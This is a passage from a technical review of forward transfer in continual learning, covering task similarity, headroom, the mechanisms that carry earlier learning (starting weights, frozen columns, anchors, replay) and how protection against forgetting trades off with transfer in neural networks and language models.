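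Just after the switch, students learned faster if the teachers were more similar. All the students then reached a plateau. Only those whose teachers were nearly orthogonal got past it and reached very low error. A student with random initial weights would have learned the second teacher without difficulty, so training on a similar first task had done harm. Lee and colleagues argue that an orthogonal first task leaves the student's weights effectively random with respect to the second, whereas a similar one leaves them correlated with the second teacher in a way that obstructs later learning.

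The students saw a new example at every step, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result. In the linear model, enough data always removes the harm from a bad start, but here the harm persisted. The network was tiny, and the effect may depend on that. Lee and colleagues' transfer score has no from-scratch baseline, so only the separate observation about random initial weights shows that the transfer was negative.

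Tasks can also be similar in different ways, which a single cosine can't distinguish. Lee and colleagues separate the features a network extracts from the way its output layer combines them. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling small digits from large ones can use the same features with different output weights. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features, but the output layer could combine them in the same way. In wider student networks, the initial speed of transfer depended roughly on the sum of the two similarities, but this pattern was much weaker at the end of training. Apart from tasks that overlapped completely, transfer was slightly better when the features differed and the output weights were moderately similar.

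Lin and colleagues tested their linear theory on a convolutional network, a standard type for images. Each task was to decide whether a handwritten digit belonged to a given set. The final error was lower when the two tasks' sets shared more digits, as the theory predicts. But this error is an average over both tasks, so part of the improvement may come from less forgetting rather than forward transfer.

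### The same rule with new inputs

In the linear model, similar tasks have similar weights for the same inputs. The tasks in the chain experiment by Redman and colleagues are similar in a different way, because the second vocabulary has new words but each value still follows from the one before it. The definition in *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning* (Benavides-Prado and Riddle, 2022) is closer to this case. Two tasks are related if some transformation from a known set, applied to the inputs, turns examples of one task into examples of the other. Renaming the words in a chain is roughly such a transformation. A learner that has worked out what the tasks have in common then only needs to find the version of it that fits the new task.

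Benavides-Prado and Riddle prove an upper limit on the error of such a learner, given enough examples of every task. Their theory assumes that the tasks are related, so it doesn't explain negative transfer. The limit also doesn't compare the learner with one trained from scratch.

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, directly tested whether a learned rule transfers to new inputs. People and networks learned where six imaginary plants grow on a circular dial in summer and in winter. They had to memorize the summer positions, but each winter position was the summer position plus a fixed angle, such as 120 degrees. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared without warning. The angle stayed the same for one group ("Same"), shifted by 30 degrees for another ("Near"), and shifted by 180 degrees for a third ("Far").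 Everyone then returned to the original plants. After exclusions there were 305 participants, each with a matching network that saw the same sequence.

The networks had two linear layers. Each plant had its own input unit, so a one-layer model would have had separate weights for every plant and could not have transferred anything. With two layers, the network could reuse the second layer's existing weights for the new plants.

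Transfer was the change in winter accuracy from the last round of the old plants to the first round of the new ones. Accuracy was 1 minus the error divided by 180 degrees. Networks in the Near group scored .13 to .14 below those in the Same group, and networks in the Far group scored about .94 below. Most of these differences come from the scoring rather than from an effect of similarity on learning. A network that kept using the old angle would lose 30/180, or .17, in the Near group and 1.00 in the Far group, so the measure is close to a zero-shot score.

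The learning curves are better evidence of transfer. Networks in the Same and Near groups improved on the new plants immediately. Those in the Far group first plateaued, much as they had at the start of their original training, so they seem to have gained little from the first task.

Activity in the hidden layer helps explain the difference. Holton and colleagues compared the planes in which the layer represented the old and new plants. The angle between these planes was 0 degrees in the Same and Near groups and 90 degrees in the Far group. The network had reused its existing representation for similar rules and built a separate one for the opposite rule.

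This reuse caused forgetting. When returned to the original plants, Near networks applied the new angle to them, while Far networks went back to the old one. In several theories, forgetting is also worst at intermediate similarity, although *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) shows that in linear regression the pattern depends on how far the number of weights exceeds the number of examples.

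People showed the same ordering, but less strongly. Accuracy fell more in the Far group than in the Same group, by .19 to .29 (95% confidence interval). This difference is much smaller than it would have been if everyone had kept using the old rule. People in the Near group were also more likely than those in the Far group to apply the new rule to the old plants.

Just under half of the Near group applied the new rule when they returned to the old plants. Holton and colleagues call these people "lumpers" and the rest "splitters". Lumpers' accuracy had fallen by only .06 when the new plants appeared, compared with .21 for splitters. Lumpers were also better at inferring the winter position of a plant for which they had never received winter feedback (.81 accuracy against .69), but they remembered the individual summer positions less well.

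Holton and colleagues reproduced this split in networks by changing the size of the initial weights. Small weights lead to "rich" learning, in which the hidden layer takes on the structure of the task. Large weights lead to "lazy" learning, in which the network relies mostly on the random features it started with. On the same Near tasks, rich networks lost .17 when the new plants appeared and lazy networks lost .43:

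| Networks in the Near group | Rich | Lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the switch | −.17 | −.43 |
| Accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | .94 | .59 |
| Probability of using the new rule on old plants | 1.00 | .20 |
| Angle between old and new representations | 0.5° | 75° |

Both kinds of network were given the same tasks, so task similarity alone cannot predict transfer. Transfer also depends on whether the network has learned what the tasks share. A network that has memorized positions has no rule to carry over, even when the rule stays nearly the same. The comparison with people is less certain, because Holton and colleagues had no recordings of brain activity and couldn't tell whether lumpers and splitters represented the plants as the networks did.

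### Headroom in language models

*Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* provides the most direct evidence on how much must be left to learn. Its main experiments fine-tune a language model with half a billion parameters by training a small set of added weights. The help from earlier tasks comes from mixing their data half and half with the new task's data, rather than from a different starting point.

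Let $S_t(N)$ be the accuracy on task *t* after training on *N* of its own examples. The paper defines headroom as

$$\text{headroom}_t(N)=S_t(N_{\max})-S_t(N)$$

where $N_{\max}$ is 500, ten times the paper's standard budget. On the numerical reasoning task described earlier, the headroom at 10 examples was .191, so the gain of .066 from earlier data was 35% of what 490 more examples would have brought.

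The gain shrank as the new task's own data grew. It stayed above zero for this task, but on some others it turned negative once there was no room left to improve, which the linear formula doesn't predict. A likely reason is that mixing in other data takes up half of the training throughout, which hurts when the new task has little left to gain from that data. In the linear model, the old task affects only the starting point, and enough new data can override it.

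When a benchmark leaves little room for improvement, even a useful method can appear to have no effect. On a popular suite of 15 language tasks, giving the same model ten times more data raised accuracy by only .02 on average. In the same study, the best of 14 ways of reusing weights from earlier tasks raised accuracy by .005, and the average lowered it by .008, even with the best source task chosen in hindsight. An earlier test on this suite had shown gains of up to .96, but about 97% of that came from an error in how the evaluation merged weights. Weak transfer on this suite is therefore little evidence against a method, and strong transfer is a reason to check the evaluation.

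How much is left to learn also depends on the model. On TRACE-8, a sequence of eight tasks that includes finance, summarization, code and arithmetic, the gain from the best source task fell steadily with model size and reached zero at 7 billion parameters. At that size, the model got close to its best performance by training on the new task's data alone.

Even when a model has room to improve on a task, training on other tasks may help little. Of eight kinds of numerical problem from the NumGLUE benchmark, seven still left room for improvement at 7 billion parameters, but the most that other tasks in the family could add had fallen from .033 to .003. The paper interprets this to mean that larger models have already learned what the tasks have in common and lack only what is specific to each.

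The paper treats headroom as an upper limit on transfer. This is exactly true in the linear example with two vectors of equal length, where even an identical earlier task can remove only the error that remains. For real networks, it is a reasonable rule of thumb. A network stuck on a hard task might gain nothing from more of the same examples but benefit from training on an easier task first, and measured headroom would not include that benefit.

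### Which earlier tasks do harm

To find out how much the choice of earlier task matters, *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* tested all 56 ordered pairs of TRACE-8 tasks. For each pair, it mixed data from one task with 50 examples of the other and compared the result with training on the 50 examples alone. The original matrix lists changes in loss, so a negative number there means that the other task helped. The table below reverses the signs, so that a positive number means help. It covers the five target tasks with short, checkable answers:

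| Source task ↓ / target task → | C-STANCE | FOMC | ScienceQA | NumGLUE-cm | NumGLUE-ds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C-STANCE** (stance of a text) | – | +.18 | −.19 | +.01 | +.69 |
| **FOMC** (finance) | +.07 | – | +.09 | −.14 | +.27 |
| **MeetingBank** (summaries) | −.02 | +.02 | −.12 | +.26 | +.53 |
| **Py150** (code) | +.03 | +.15 | −.16 | +.10 | +.28 |
| **ScienceQA** (science questions) | +.04 | +.09 | – | −.26 | +.47 |
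| **NumGLUE-cm** (arithmetic) | −.01 | +.04 | +.03 | – | +.88 |
| **NumGLUE-ds** (arithmetic) | −.01 | +.11 | +.01 | +.20 | – |
| **20Minuten** (text generation) | −.06 | +.02 | −.27 | +.16 | .00 |

Transfer hurt performance in ten of the 56 pairs, all of them in this table. The other three target tasks, which require generating longer text, benefited from every source.

Task similarity explains some of the results. C-STANCE and FOMC are each other's best sources, and the largest gain in the matrix is from one arithmetic task to the other. But stance detection helps NumGLUE-ds almost as much as arithmetic does, which is hard to attribute to shared content. With only 50 examples, part of the benefit may come from practice at a more general skill, such as giving an answer in the expected form.

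Transfer is also asymmetric. ScienceQA harms NumGLUE-cm by .26, while NumGLUE-cm slightly helps ScienceQA. A similarity score that is the same in both directions, such as a cosine, cannot account for this difference. The linear model allows for asymmetry if one task's weight vector is longer than the other's. Starting from the long vector can overshoot the short one even at a fairly high cosine, whereas starting from the short vector covers part of the distance to the long one. This is only an analogy, because the language model was trained on mixed data instead of starting from old weights.

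The paper attributes this to the direction of the weight updates. Every batch from another task changes the same added weights that the new task is using. If both tasks push those weights in similar directions, the other task's batches speed up learning, but if the directions conflict, they undo some of it. So tasks on different subjects may help each other, and tasks on the same subject may conflict.

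The results for the NumGLUE family fit this view, since sharing a subject did not guarantee a benefit. All eight tasks involve numerical reasoning, yet 25 of the 56 pairs show a loss in accuracy. Most of the losses are small, at most .030, and some are probably noise. Accuracy on the first type of problem improved with every source task, by .012 to .060, while accuracy on the third type improved with only one.

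In other cases, it hardly matters which task came first. The paper tested six target tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. All six had room for improvement, and other data helped on five, but related and unrelated sources helped about equally.

Negative transfer can thus have several causes, which respond differently to more data and to changes in the starting weights. If the old solution is too far from the new one, shrinking the old weights or adding data from the new task should help. If the network is stuck on a plateau, as Lee and colleagues' student networks were, more data will not free it, but restarting from random weights would. Conflict between mixed batches lasts as long as the mixing does, so the remedy is to use a different source or mix in less of the current one. Loss of plasticity is another possible cause. A single negative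 score doesn't distinguish between these causes, but rerunning the new task with more data, with shrunken weights and with random weights would rule some of them out.

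## What carries earlier learning into a new task

A carrier is whatever brings earlier learning into a new task. In the linear model, the only carrier was the weights at the start of training. In the language model experiments, it was old examples mixed into the new data. The same earlier task can help a new one, harm it or have no effect, depending on the carrier.

### Starting weights

The simplest way to carry earlier learning into a new task is to start training from the old network's weights. Nothing keeps these weights from changing, so continued training may erase their influence, an effect known as wash-out.

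A single weight *w* is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the training loss on the new task is $\frac{k}{2}(w-w^*)^2$, where $w^*$ is the value that best fits the training examples and *k* measures how strongly they constrain the weight. After *t* steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$,

$$w_t-w^*=(1-\eta k)^t\,(w_0-w^*)$$

If $\eta k$ is 0.01, 61% of the initial gap remains after 50 steps, but less than 1% after 500. A good starting value therefore shortens training but doesn't change the final result. If the examples don't constrain the weight, *k* is 0 and training never changes the starting value. This is why the starting weights had a permanent effect in the linear model, which had fewer examples than weights.

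A network can also lose the skills in its starting weights before it needs them. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) showed this for agents that learn from rewards, in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. An agent may begin with useful skills for a whole game but at first meet only some of its situations. As its weights adapt to those, it gets worse at situations it hasn't reached yet. Standard methods for preventing forgetting largely solved the problem. With them, an agent scored over 10,000 points in one scenario of the dungeon game NetHack, where the previous best for a neural network was 5,000.

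### Frozen features and columns

Freezing the old weights prevents later training from washing out what they learned. *Self-Attention Meta-Learner for Continual Learning* (Sokar, Mocanu and Pechenizkiy, 2021) first trains a network on many small image tasks, favouring features from which it can learn a new task in a few steps. These features then stay fixed, and every task in the sequence gets its own new layers on top. A small module after each shared layer multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, so that a task can draw mainly on the relevant features. This mechanism, called attention in the paper, selects features within a layer, whereas attention in a transformer selects tokens to read from. Because the shared part never changes during the sequence, all the help with a new task comes from the practice tasks and none from earlier tasks in the sequence.

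Frozen features fail when the new task needs something they lack, as when Rusu and colleagues retrained only the output layer on altered versions of Pong. Their progressive networks avoid this by training a whole new network, called a column, which can also read the features of the frozen old ones through lateral connections. With one old column, layer *i* of the new column computes

$$h_i=f\bigl(W_i\,h_{i-1}+U_i\,\tilde h_{i-1}\bigr)$$

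where $h_{i-1}$ and $\tilde h_{i-1}$ are the outputs of the previous layer in the new and old columns, and *f* sets negative values to zero. Each further old column adds a term with its own *U*. The new task trains only *W* and *U*. It can ignore an old feature by making the corresponding weights in *U* small, and it can learn its own features in *W*.

Rusu and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on variants of Pong, on other Atari games and in 3D mazes. The scores are average performance during training, as a percentage of that of a network trained from scratch, with medians in brackets:

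| Carrier | Pong variants | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old features, new output layer only | 35 (7) | 41 (21) | 88 (85) |
| Old weights, all free to change | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| Frozen column with random weights | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Frozen column trained on one earlier task | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |

Part of the benefit on Pong and in the mazes did not come from earlier learning, since adding a random, untrained column also helped. On Atari, progressive networks and ordinary fine-tuning were about equal on average, though progressive networks had positive transfer on 8 of 12 games and fine-tuning on only 5. In the mazes, a few tasks account for the progressive networks' mean of 491%, since their median is close to that of fine-tuning. All the scores are averages of the best 3 of 25 runs, so they reflect each method's performance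 with good settings more than its usual performance.

Rusu and colleagues also measured how sensitive the network's choices were to small changes in each column's features. When the second task was Pong with a horizontally flipped screen, the new column reused the old visual features but had to relearn how to act on them. Across the Atari games, transfer was worst when the new column relied completely on old visual features and best when it used a mixture of old and new ones. The researchers suggest that old features can lead quickly to a mediocre solution that training then fails to improve.

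Progressive networks have two practical drawbacks. Someone has to specify the task so that the network uses the right column. Also, each column connects to all earlier ones, so the number of lateral connections grows with the square of the number of tasks.

*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) replaces each full lateral matrix with the product of two thin matrices. For layers of width *d*, this reduces the number of weights from $d^2$ to 2*rd*, or from 160,000 to 6,400 when *d* is 400 and the rank *r* is 8. Each connection also has a learned gate between 0 and 1 that can shut it off. On twelve simulated robot tasks, the gated version succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 90.3% for separate networks trained from scratch and 77.4% for the original dense version.

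The dense version scored low because it never succeeded on two tasks. On the other ten it averaged 92.9%, slightly above the 90.7% from scratch. If the tasks were learned in the order listed, some of the gated version's advantage isn't transfer, because reaching came first, when there were no earlier columns to reuse. The gated version still scored 96.7% on reaching, compared with 87.3% for the from-scratch network, a larger gap than the average gain over all twelve tasks. Each result is a mean of only three runs.

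In a further test, the network learned to pick up and place objects with different robot arms in a second simulator. Kushawaha and colleagues measured what share of the signal in a new column came from each earlier column. As the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 50, the share from the original twelve tasks fell from 42% to 25% on the first new task and from about a quarter to at most 3% on the others. This fits the idea that earlier learning matters most when new data is scarce, although a larger share of the signal doesn't necessarily mean more help with the task.

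### Masks, modules and recycled units

A network can divide a fixed set of weights among its tasks instead of growing. PackNet, one of the methods that Wołczyk and colleagues tested on sequences of robot tasks, prunes the network after each task, freezes the weights it keeps and leaves the rest for later tasks. Its forward transfer was 0.26 on a sequence of ten tasks but 0.18 on a sequence that went through the same ten tasks twice. Transfer was lower even though the network had already learned every task in the second half, probably because little free capacity remained by then.

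*Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Durstewitz and Koppe, 2026) addresses the shortage with recyclable units. Its recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself at every step, has to imitate one physical or mathematical system after another. The network observes only the starting point and must keep producing the right kind of motion long afterward.

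Each free unit has a gate *g* between 0 and 1, and the connection from unit *j* to unit *i* has the effective weight

$$\widetilde W_{ij}=g_i\,g_j\,W_{ij}$$

A closed gate removes a unit completely. All free units take part at first, and a penalty closes the gates of units that contribute too little. After training, the method freezes units with gates above 0.5 and resets the others for the next task. Later units can take input from frozen ones, but connections in the other direction stay at zero, so new learning cannot change old behaviour.

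To test whether reuse helped, Hashemi and colleagues trained networks with and without connections from old units to new ones. One task sequence consisted of four versions of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations known for chaotic motion, which differed in a single parameter. On this sequence, every network variant with reuse connections gave a better trade-off between accuracy and number of units than the variant without them. On a mixed sequence of four different systems, reuse had no clear advantage. Relative to connections within a task, the reuse connections were also stronger in the Lorenz sequence than in the mixed one. This would be expected if related tasks share useful computations, but the size of a weight does not show what it transmits, and Hashemi and colleagues say it is still unclear what the network transfers. Recycling also only postpones the shortage of units, because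 frozen units are never released.

### Adapters and anchors

For large language models, the usual module is an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour of a frozen base model. LoRA, a common type, replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA* and trains only the thin matrices *A* and *B*. Training on a new task can start from an old adapter, or several adapters can be combined and used without further training. The second option avoids overwriting earlier learning, but the model cannot learn from the new task's data.

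An anchor is a compromise between a free starting point and a frozen module. It adds a penalty for moving away from old weights. In the general form given by Ling and Bohn (2021), in *A Deep Learning Framework for Lifelong Machine Learning*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)=L_t(\theta)+\sum_i b_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{target}})^2$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on the new task. A weight with $b_i=0$ is free, and one with an infinite $b_i$ is frozen. For the single weight considered earlier, with an anchor at the old value *s*, training settles at

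$$w=\frac{k\,w^*+2b\,s}{k+2b}$$

The old value *s* keeps influencing the weight however long training lasts. This helps if *s* is closer than $w^*$ to the value that works best on new inputs, or if *s* and $w^*$ lie on opposite sides of it. Otherwise, the anchor permanently keeps the weight away from that best value.

### Replayed data

Replay keeps some examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into training on the new one. If half of the training data is old and the old examples constrain the weight with strength $k_s$, the weight settles at

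$$w=\frac{k\,w^*+k_s\,s}{k+k_s}$$

The result for replay resembles the one for the anchor, but replayed data pulls hard only on weights that mattered for the old task. A simple anchor pulls every weight equally toward its old value, even if that value was arbitrary.

Researchers normally use replay to prevent forgetting, but it can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained small language models on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction following. Mixing web text into the second stage lowered the error on the new material by as much as having 1.49 times as much mathematics, 1.09 times as much code or 1.87 times as much instruction data. Replay no longer helped when most of the new material had already appeared in the first stage.

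Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations for why less relevant data would, surprisingly, help: replay slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it limits overfitting to a small sample. Neither explanation requires the old data to teach anything specific about the new task. In one test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to navigate websites, and replaying general instructions worked better than replaying demonstrations from another web navigation task. Replay may therefore help partly by preserving what the starting weights already contain.

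Replay can also reduce forward transfer. It did so in the study of 100 pairs of robot tasks, where Wołczyk and colleagues kept all the experience from the first task and continued to train on it during the second. Training the new network to imitate the old one's actions had no clear effect on pairs of tasks, but in a sequence of ten tasks it raised the transfer score to .41, compared with .31 for plain fine-tuning. Imitating the old critic as well was harmful.

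### Comparing carriers directly

Most of these studies change the tasks, the network and the carrier all at once. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* instead varies only the carrier. It takes the five TRACE-8 tasks with short answers, pairs each with its best source task, and trains an adapter on the new task with the same source and budget in each case. These are mean accuracies over five runs:

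| How the source task enters | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | .4472 | – |
| Source adapter as starting weights | about the same | none |
| Weak anchor toward the source adapter | .4526 | +.0054 |
| Strong anchor toward the source adapter | .4410 | −.0062 |
| Source examples mixed in throughout | .4547 | +.0075 |

Starting from the source adapter's weights gave an early advantage, but continued training erased it. The weak anchor kept roughly two thirds of the gain from mixing, according to the paper, or 72% by these averages. The paper concludes that whatever carries the earlier learning must persist, and that this matters more than whether it is weights or data.

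The differences are very small. Mixing added three quarters of a percentage point, and its lead over the weak anchor was .0021. Individual results in a related set of the paper's runs had standard errors of .002 to .010, so it is uncertain whether mixing is better than the weak anchor. The evidence that starting weights did not help is stronger, because they gave no reliable gain on these tasks at any budget from 10 to 500 examples.

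Mixing in old data also reduces how often the model sees each new example. The paper's standard setup has 500 training steps with four examples each, so a model with 50 new examples goes through them 40 times, or 20 times if half of the data is old. Some of the gain may therefore come from less overfitting, as in Kotha and Liang's explanation. Less overfitting can't explain all of it, since the choice of source also mattered. On the numerical reasoning task with 10 examples, replaying all the earlier tasks equally gave less than half the gain of replaying a well-chosen one. Training on the new data alone for half as many steps would show how much of the remaining gain is due to fewer repetitions.

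### When starting weights are enough

Starting a new task from previously learned weights clearly helped in other studies. It nearly doubled average performance on the Pong variants, and Wołczyk and colleagues got positive transfer by carrying over the critic's weights. ALBERT also started each new vocabulary from its old weights and learned it faster.

The findings disagree partly because they rely on different measures. These three results are based on average performance during training or the number of epochs needed to reach a threshold, both of which favor early learning. The carrier comparison uses final accuracy, which does not reflect a temporary advantage.

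Neither the number of new examples, at least between 10 and 500, nor the length of training explains the difference by itself. The robot tasks lasted a million steps each, so the effect of the old weights had far more time to fade than it did over 500 steps, although an average over training still includes any early benefit.

The baseline's prior training seems to matter more. A Pong network that starts from scratch has to learn to detect the ball, so starting from old weights can save a lot of training. In the carrier comparison, even the baseline starts from a pre-trained language model, and an old adapter contains only what that model lacked for one task. The paper suggests that adapters for two related tasks may have little in common, because the base model already covers what the tasks share. Starting from an old adapter's weights would then help little.

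Pre-training shows that earlier learning can help with a new task even if the weights that carry it change during training. When practitioners fine-tune all the weights of a model such as BERT, its earlier learning enters only through the starting weights, but the result is usually far better than training from random weights. In the adapter experiments, by contrast, the base model stays frozen throughout.

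A persistent carrier can also harm transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues' frozen critic was as persistent as a carrier can be, yet it strongly harmed transfer. Replaying all old robot data and anchoring the language model too strongly were also harmful. A persistent carrier keeps influencing learning in the same way, whether or not that suits the new task. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's: when a pre-trained model trains repeatedly on a few new examples and success is measured by final accuracy, help from a suitable earlier task is more likely to last if its carrier stays active.

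### Choosing what to replay

Finding a suitable source by trying every pair of tasks is too expensive in practice. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* predicts good sources from the first step that each task would make the model take. It gives every task the same untrained adapter, computes the gradient of the loss on ten batches without updating any weights, and averages the results. This average is the task's gradient signature:

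$$g_t=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b=1}^{m}\nabla_B L(b)\Big|_{(A_0,B_0)},\qquad \text{score}(j,t)=\cos(g_j,g_t)$$

Here *m* is the number of batches, and $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the shared starting values. Because the matrix *B* starts at zero, the gradient for *A* is also zero, so the gradient for *B* describes the whole first step.

The reasoning behind the score is simple. A small step of length $\epsilon$ that reduces the loss on source task *j* changes the loss on new task *t* by approximately

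$$\Delta L_t\approx-\epsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos(g_j,g_t)$$

The sign of the cosine therefore predicts whether a step on the old task helps or hurts the new one.

The paper tested this by taking one step on the new task and then a second step of equal size on other data. A second step on more data from the new task reduced the loss by 1.08. A step on the source with the most similar signature reduced it by 0.30, a step on a source of middling similarity by 0.12, and a step on the least similar source by 0.02. The test was informative only at the start of training, before the model had largely fitted its 50 examples.

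The signature picked the best of seven possible sources for four of the eight target tasks. Measures based on the similarity of inputs or the shape of the datasets did so for between zero and two. Random picks would be right four or more times only about 2% of the time, so the signature probably contains useful information. But eight targets are too few to show that it is better than a method that was right twice. The signature succeeded on four of the five tasks with short answers and on none of the three text generation tasks.

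The paper's algorithm, Transfer-Selective Replay, uses these signatures to decide what to replay. After each task, it stores the signature, 100 examples and a copy of the adapter. When a new task arrives, it proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the new task's signature and its cosine with each stored one.
2. It divides the cosines by .1 and turns them into probabilities with a softmax. Cosines of .5, .3 and .1, for example, become probabilities of about .87, .12 and .02.
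3. At each training step, it uses a batch from the new task half of the time. Otherwise, it draws an old task according to these probabilities and uses a batch of its stored examples.
4. It adds a penalty for departing from the predictions of a stored adapter. For old examples, this is the adapter saved after that task, and for new examples it is the one from the best-matching task.

The penalty in the last step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions. In separate tests, choosing an adapter at random worked about as well as choosing the best one for each batch, so the penalty seems to stabilize training more than it transfers knowledge.

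With 50 examples per task, the algorithm had the best final accuracy in all four main settings. Accuracy just after learning each task is the better guide to forward transfer, because final accuracy also depends on forgetting:

| Sequence and model size | No replay, just after | Equal replay, just after | Selective, just after | Equal replay, final | Selective, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-8, 0.5 billion | .398 | .427 | .439 | .451 | .475 |
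| TRACE-8, 7 billion | .660 | .662 | .670 | .656 | .684 |
| NumGLUE, 0.5 billion | .316 | .314 | .330 | .336 | .353 |
| NumGLUE, 7 billion | .587 | .579 | .582 | .578 | .588 |

Just after learning a new task, selective replay scored higher than equal replay in every setting, but only by .003 to .016. On TRACE-8 with the smaller model, the gap was .012, less than the standard deviations between runs (.017 and .024). In the same setting, a distillation method that stored no old examples matched equal replay's score of .427 on new tasks. On NumGLUE with the larger model, plain training without replay scored highest on new tasks.

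Most of the improvement in final accuracy on TRACE-8 with the smaller model seems to come from the choice of stored adapter. When the most recent adapter was always the reference, accuracy was .436 just after learning and .459 at the end. Using the adapter saved with each task instead, with the same selection of old examples, raised the first figure by .003 and the second by .016.

The method requires permission to keep old data, which may be unavailable for private or regulated data. It also helps less when the tasks are closely related. The NumGLUE signatures were too similar to distinguish well between sources, and in a controlled test with the smaller model, mixing all the sources gave an accuracy of .348, compared with .342 for a single selected source.

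## Whether remembering old tasks helps with new ones

Researchers developed replay, anchors and frozen weights largely to prevent forgetting. Remembering old tasks also seems likely to help a network learn new ones, because it has more knowledge to reuse. Experimental results on this conflict, partly because studies measure transfer in different ways.

### The cost of protection

The *Continual World* benchmark by Wołczyk and colleagues is the main evidence that protecting old knowledge reduces forward transfer. In its main sequence, the simulated robot arm learned ten tasks in order, then repeated them in the same order. The benchmark measured forgetting as the drop in a task's success rate from the end of its own training to the end of the whole sequence, and forward transfer as the area score.

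| Method | How it protects old tasks | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not at all | .73 | +.20 |
| A-GEM | Corrects updates that would raise the error on stored examples | .71 | +.13 |
| L2 | Penalizes changes to all weights equally | .02 | −.71 |
| MAS | Penalizes changes to weights that strongly affect the output | .00 | −.52 |
| VCL | Keeps a probability distribution over the weights close to the old one | .01 | −.49 |
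| EWC | Penalizes changes to weights that mattered for old tasks | .02 | −.17 |
| Perfect Memory | Replays all past experience | .07 | −1.34 |
| PackNet | Freezes a share of the weights for each task | .00 | +.19 |

Six methods nearly eliminated forgetting, but five of them did worse on new tasks, averaged over training, than a network starting from scratch. The penalty methods penalize changes to the weights learned on old tasks, so they probably kept the weights too far from solutions to the new ones.

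The amount of transfer lost depended heavily on the method. L2 and EWC had equally little forgetting, but EWC lost far less transfer because it left unimportant weights freer to change. PackNet had no forgetting and transferred about as well as fine-tuning. Perfect Memory's very low score may be specific to learning from rewards. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that replay interfered with the critic, which most of the other methods left free to adapt. They also tuned every method for average success across all tasks at the end of training, which favours strong protection against forgetting, so weaker penalties might have transferred better.

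No method came close to the transfer that seemed possible. Wołczyk and colleagues used separate two-task tests to find which earlier task helped each task most, and these best scores averaged .46. Fine-tuning scored .32 on the first ten tasks and only .08 on the second ten, although the network had already practised them all. Another explanation besides forgetting is that the system discarded its stored experience at each change of task and collected more by acting at random. Training on those random actions lowered performance. Keeping the old experience, or exploring with the current policy, improved transfer from a task to itself.

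The benchmark also provides evidence that forgetting hurts transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues trained networks on three tasks, A, B and C, chosen so that A helped C a lot, while B helped it less or even harmed it. Training on B in between reduced A's benefit to C. The network may have forgotten something useful from A, but training on B may also have made the weights a poor starting point for learning C. PackNet had trouble with these sequences too, even though it freezes A's weights, so forgetting is probably not the only cause.

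### Probing what the network kept

Chen and colleagues attribute results like these to the way transfer was measured. They designed their few-shot probe to exclude the limits that protecting old tasks from being forgotten places on new learning, and applied it to six sequences of image tasks. Four sequences came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which are standard collections of labelled photographs, and had different classes in each task. The other two came from CLEAR and kept the same classes but used photographs from successive years.

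They then ranked all their methods and runs by how little each forgot and by how well it did on the probe, and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical orders. With ten examples per class and networks that started from random weights, the correlations ranged from .40 to .88, so networks that forgot less tended to transfer better on all six benchmarks. This mostly held when they retrained the whole network on the few examples instead of freezing it. The correlations were then between .49 and .93 on five benchmarks, but on the sixth, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 classes per task, they were at most .28 and could easily have been chance.

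Chen and colleagues also tested two of the penalty methods from *Continual World*, on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network:

| Method | Forgetting, robot tasks | Area score, robot tasks | Forgetting, images | Probe accuracy, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | .73 | +.20 | .32 | .716 |
| L2 | .02 | −.71 | .26 | .727 |
| EWC | .02 | −.17 | .22 | .743 |

Fine-tuning has the best transfer in one study and the worst in the other. The change of measure may not be the only reason. Protection was also much milder in the image experiment, where it removed at most about a third of the forgetting, compared with nearly all of it on the robot tasks. The confidence intervals for fine-tuning and EWC on the probe also overlap.

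Chen and colleagues' 100-task ImageNet sequence allows a cleaner comparison because both measures apply to the same runs. Replaying a few old examples cut forgetting from .55 to .28. Accuracy just after learning each new task was .697 with replay and .722 with fine-tuning, so by this measure replay hurt the learning of new tasks. Yet across all the methods on this benchmark, those that forgot less tended to have better probe accuracy, with correlations of .79 to .85.

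It is less clear whether remembering caused the better probe scores. The two methods that generally forgot least were joint training on old and new tasks and FOMAML, which practises learning from a few batches at a time. Both could use all the earlier tasks' data, while fine-tuning had none of it and replay had only a few examples per class. Training on more varied images at once could have improved the features directly, with less forgetting as a side effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that networks that forget less have more diverse features, which separate classes better, but the correlation between forgetting and their diversity score was weak on three of the six benchmarks.

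They also acknowledge that remembering an old task could hurt performance on a new one if the two conflict, though they consider such conflicts very rare. The language experiments described earlier found many task pairs with negative transfer, which suggests that conflicts are more common than that, at least when old data stays in the training mix.

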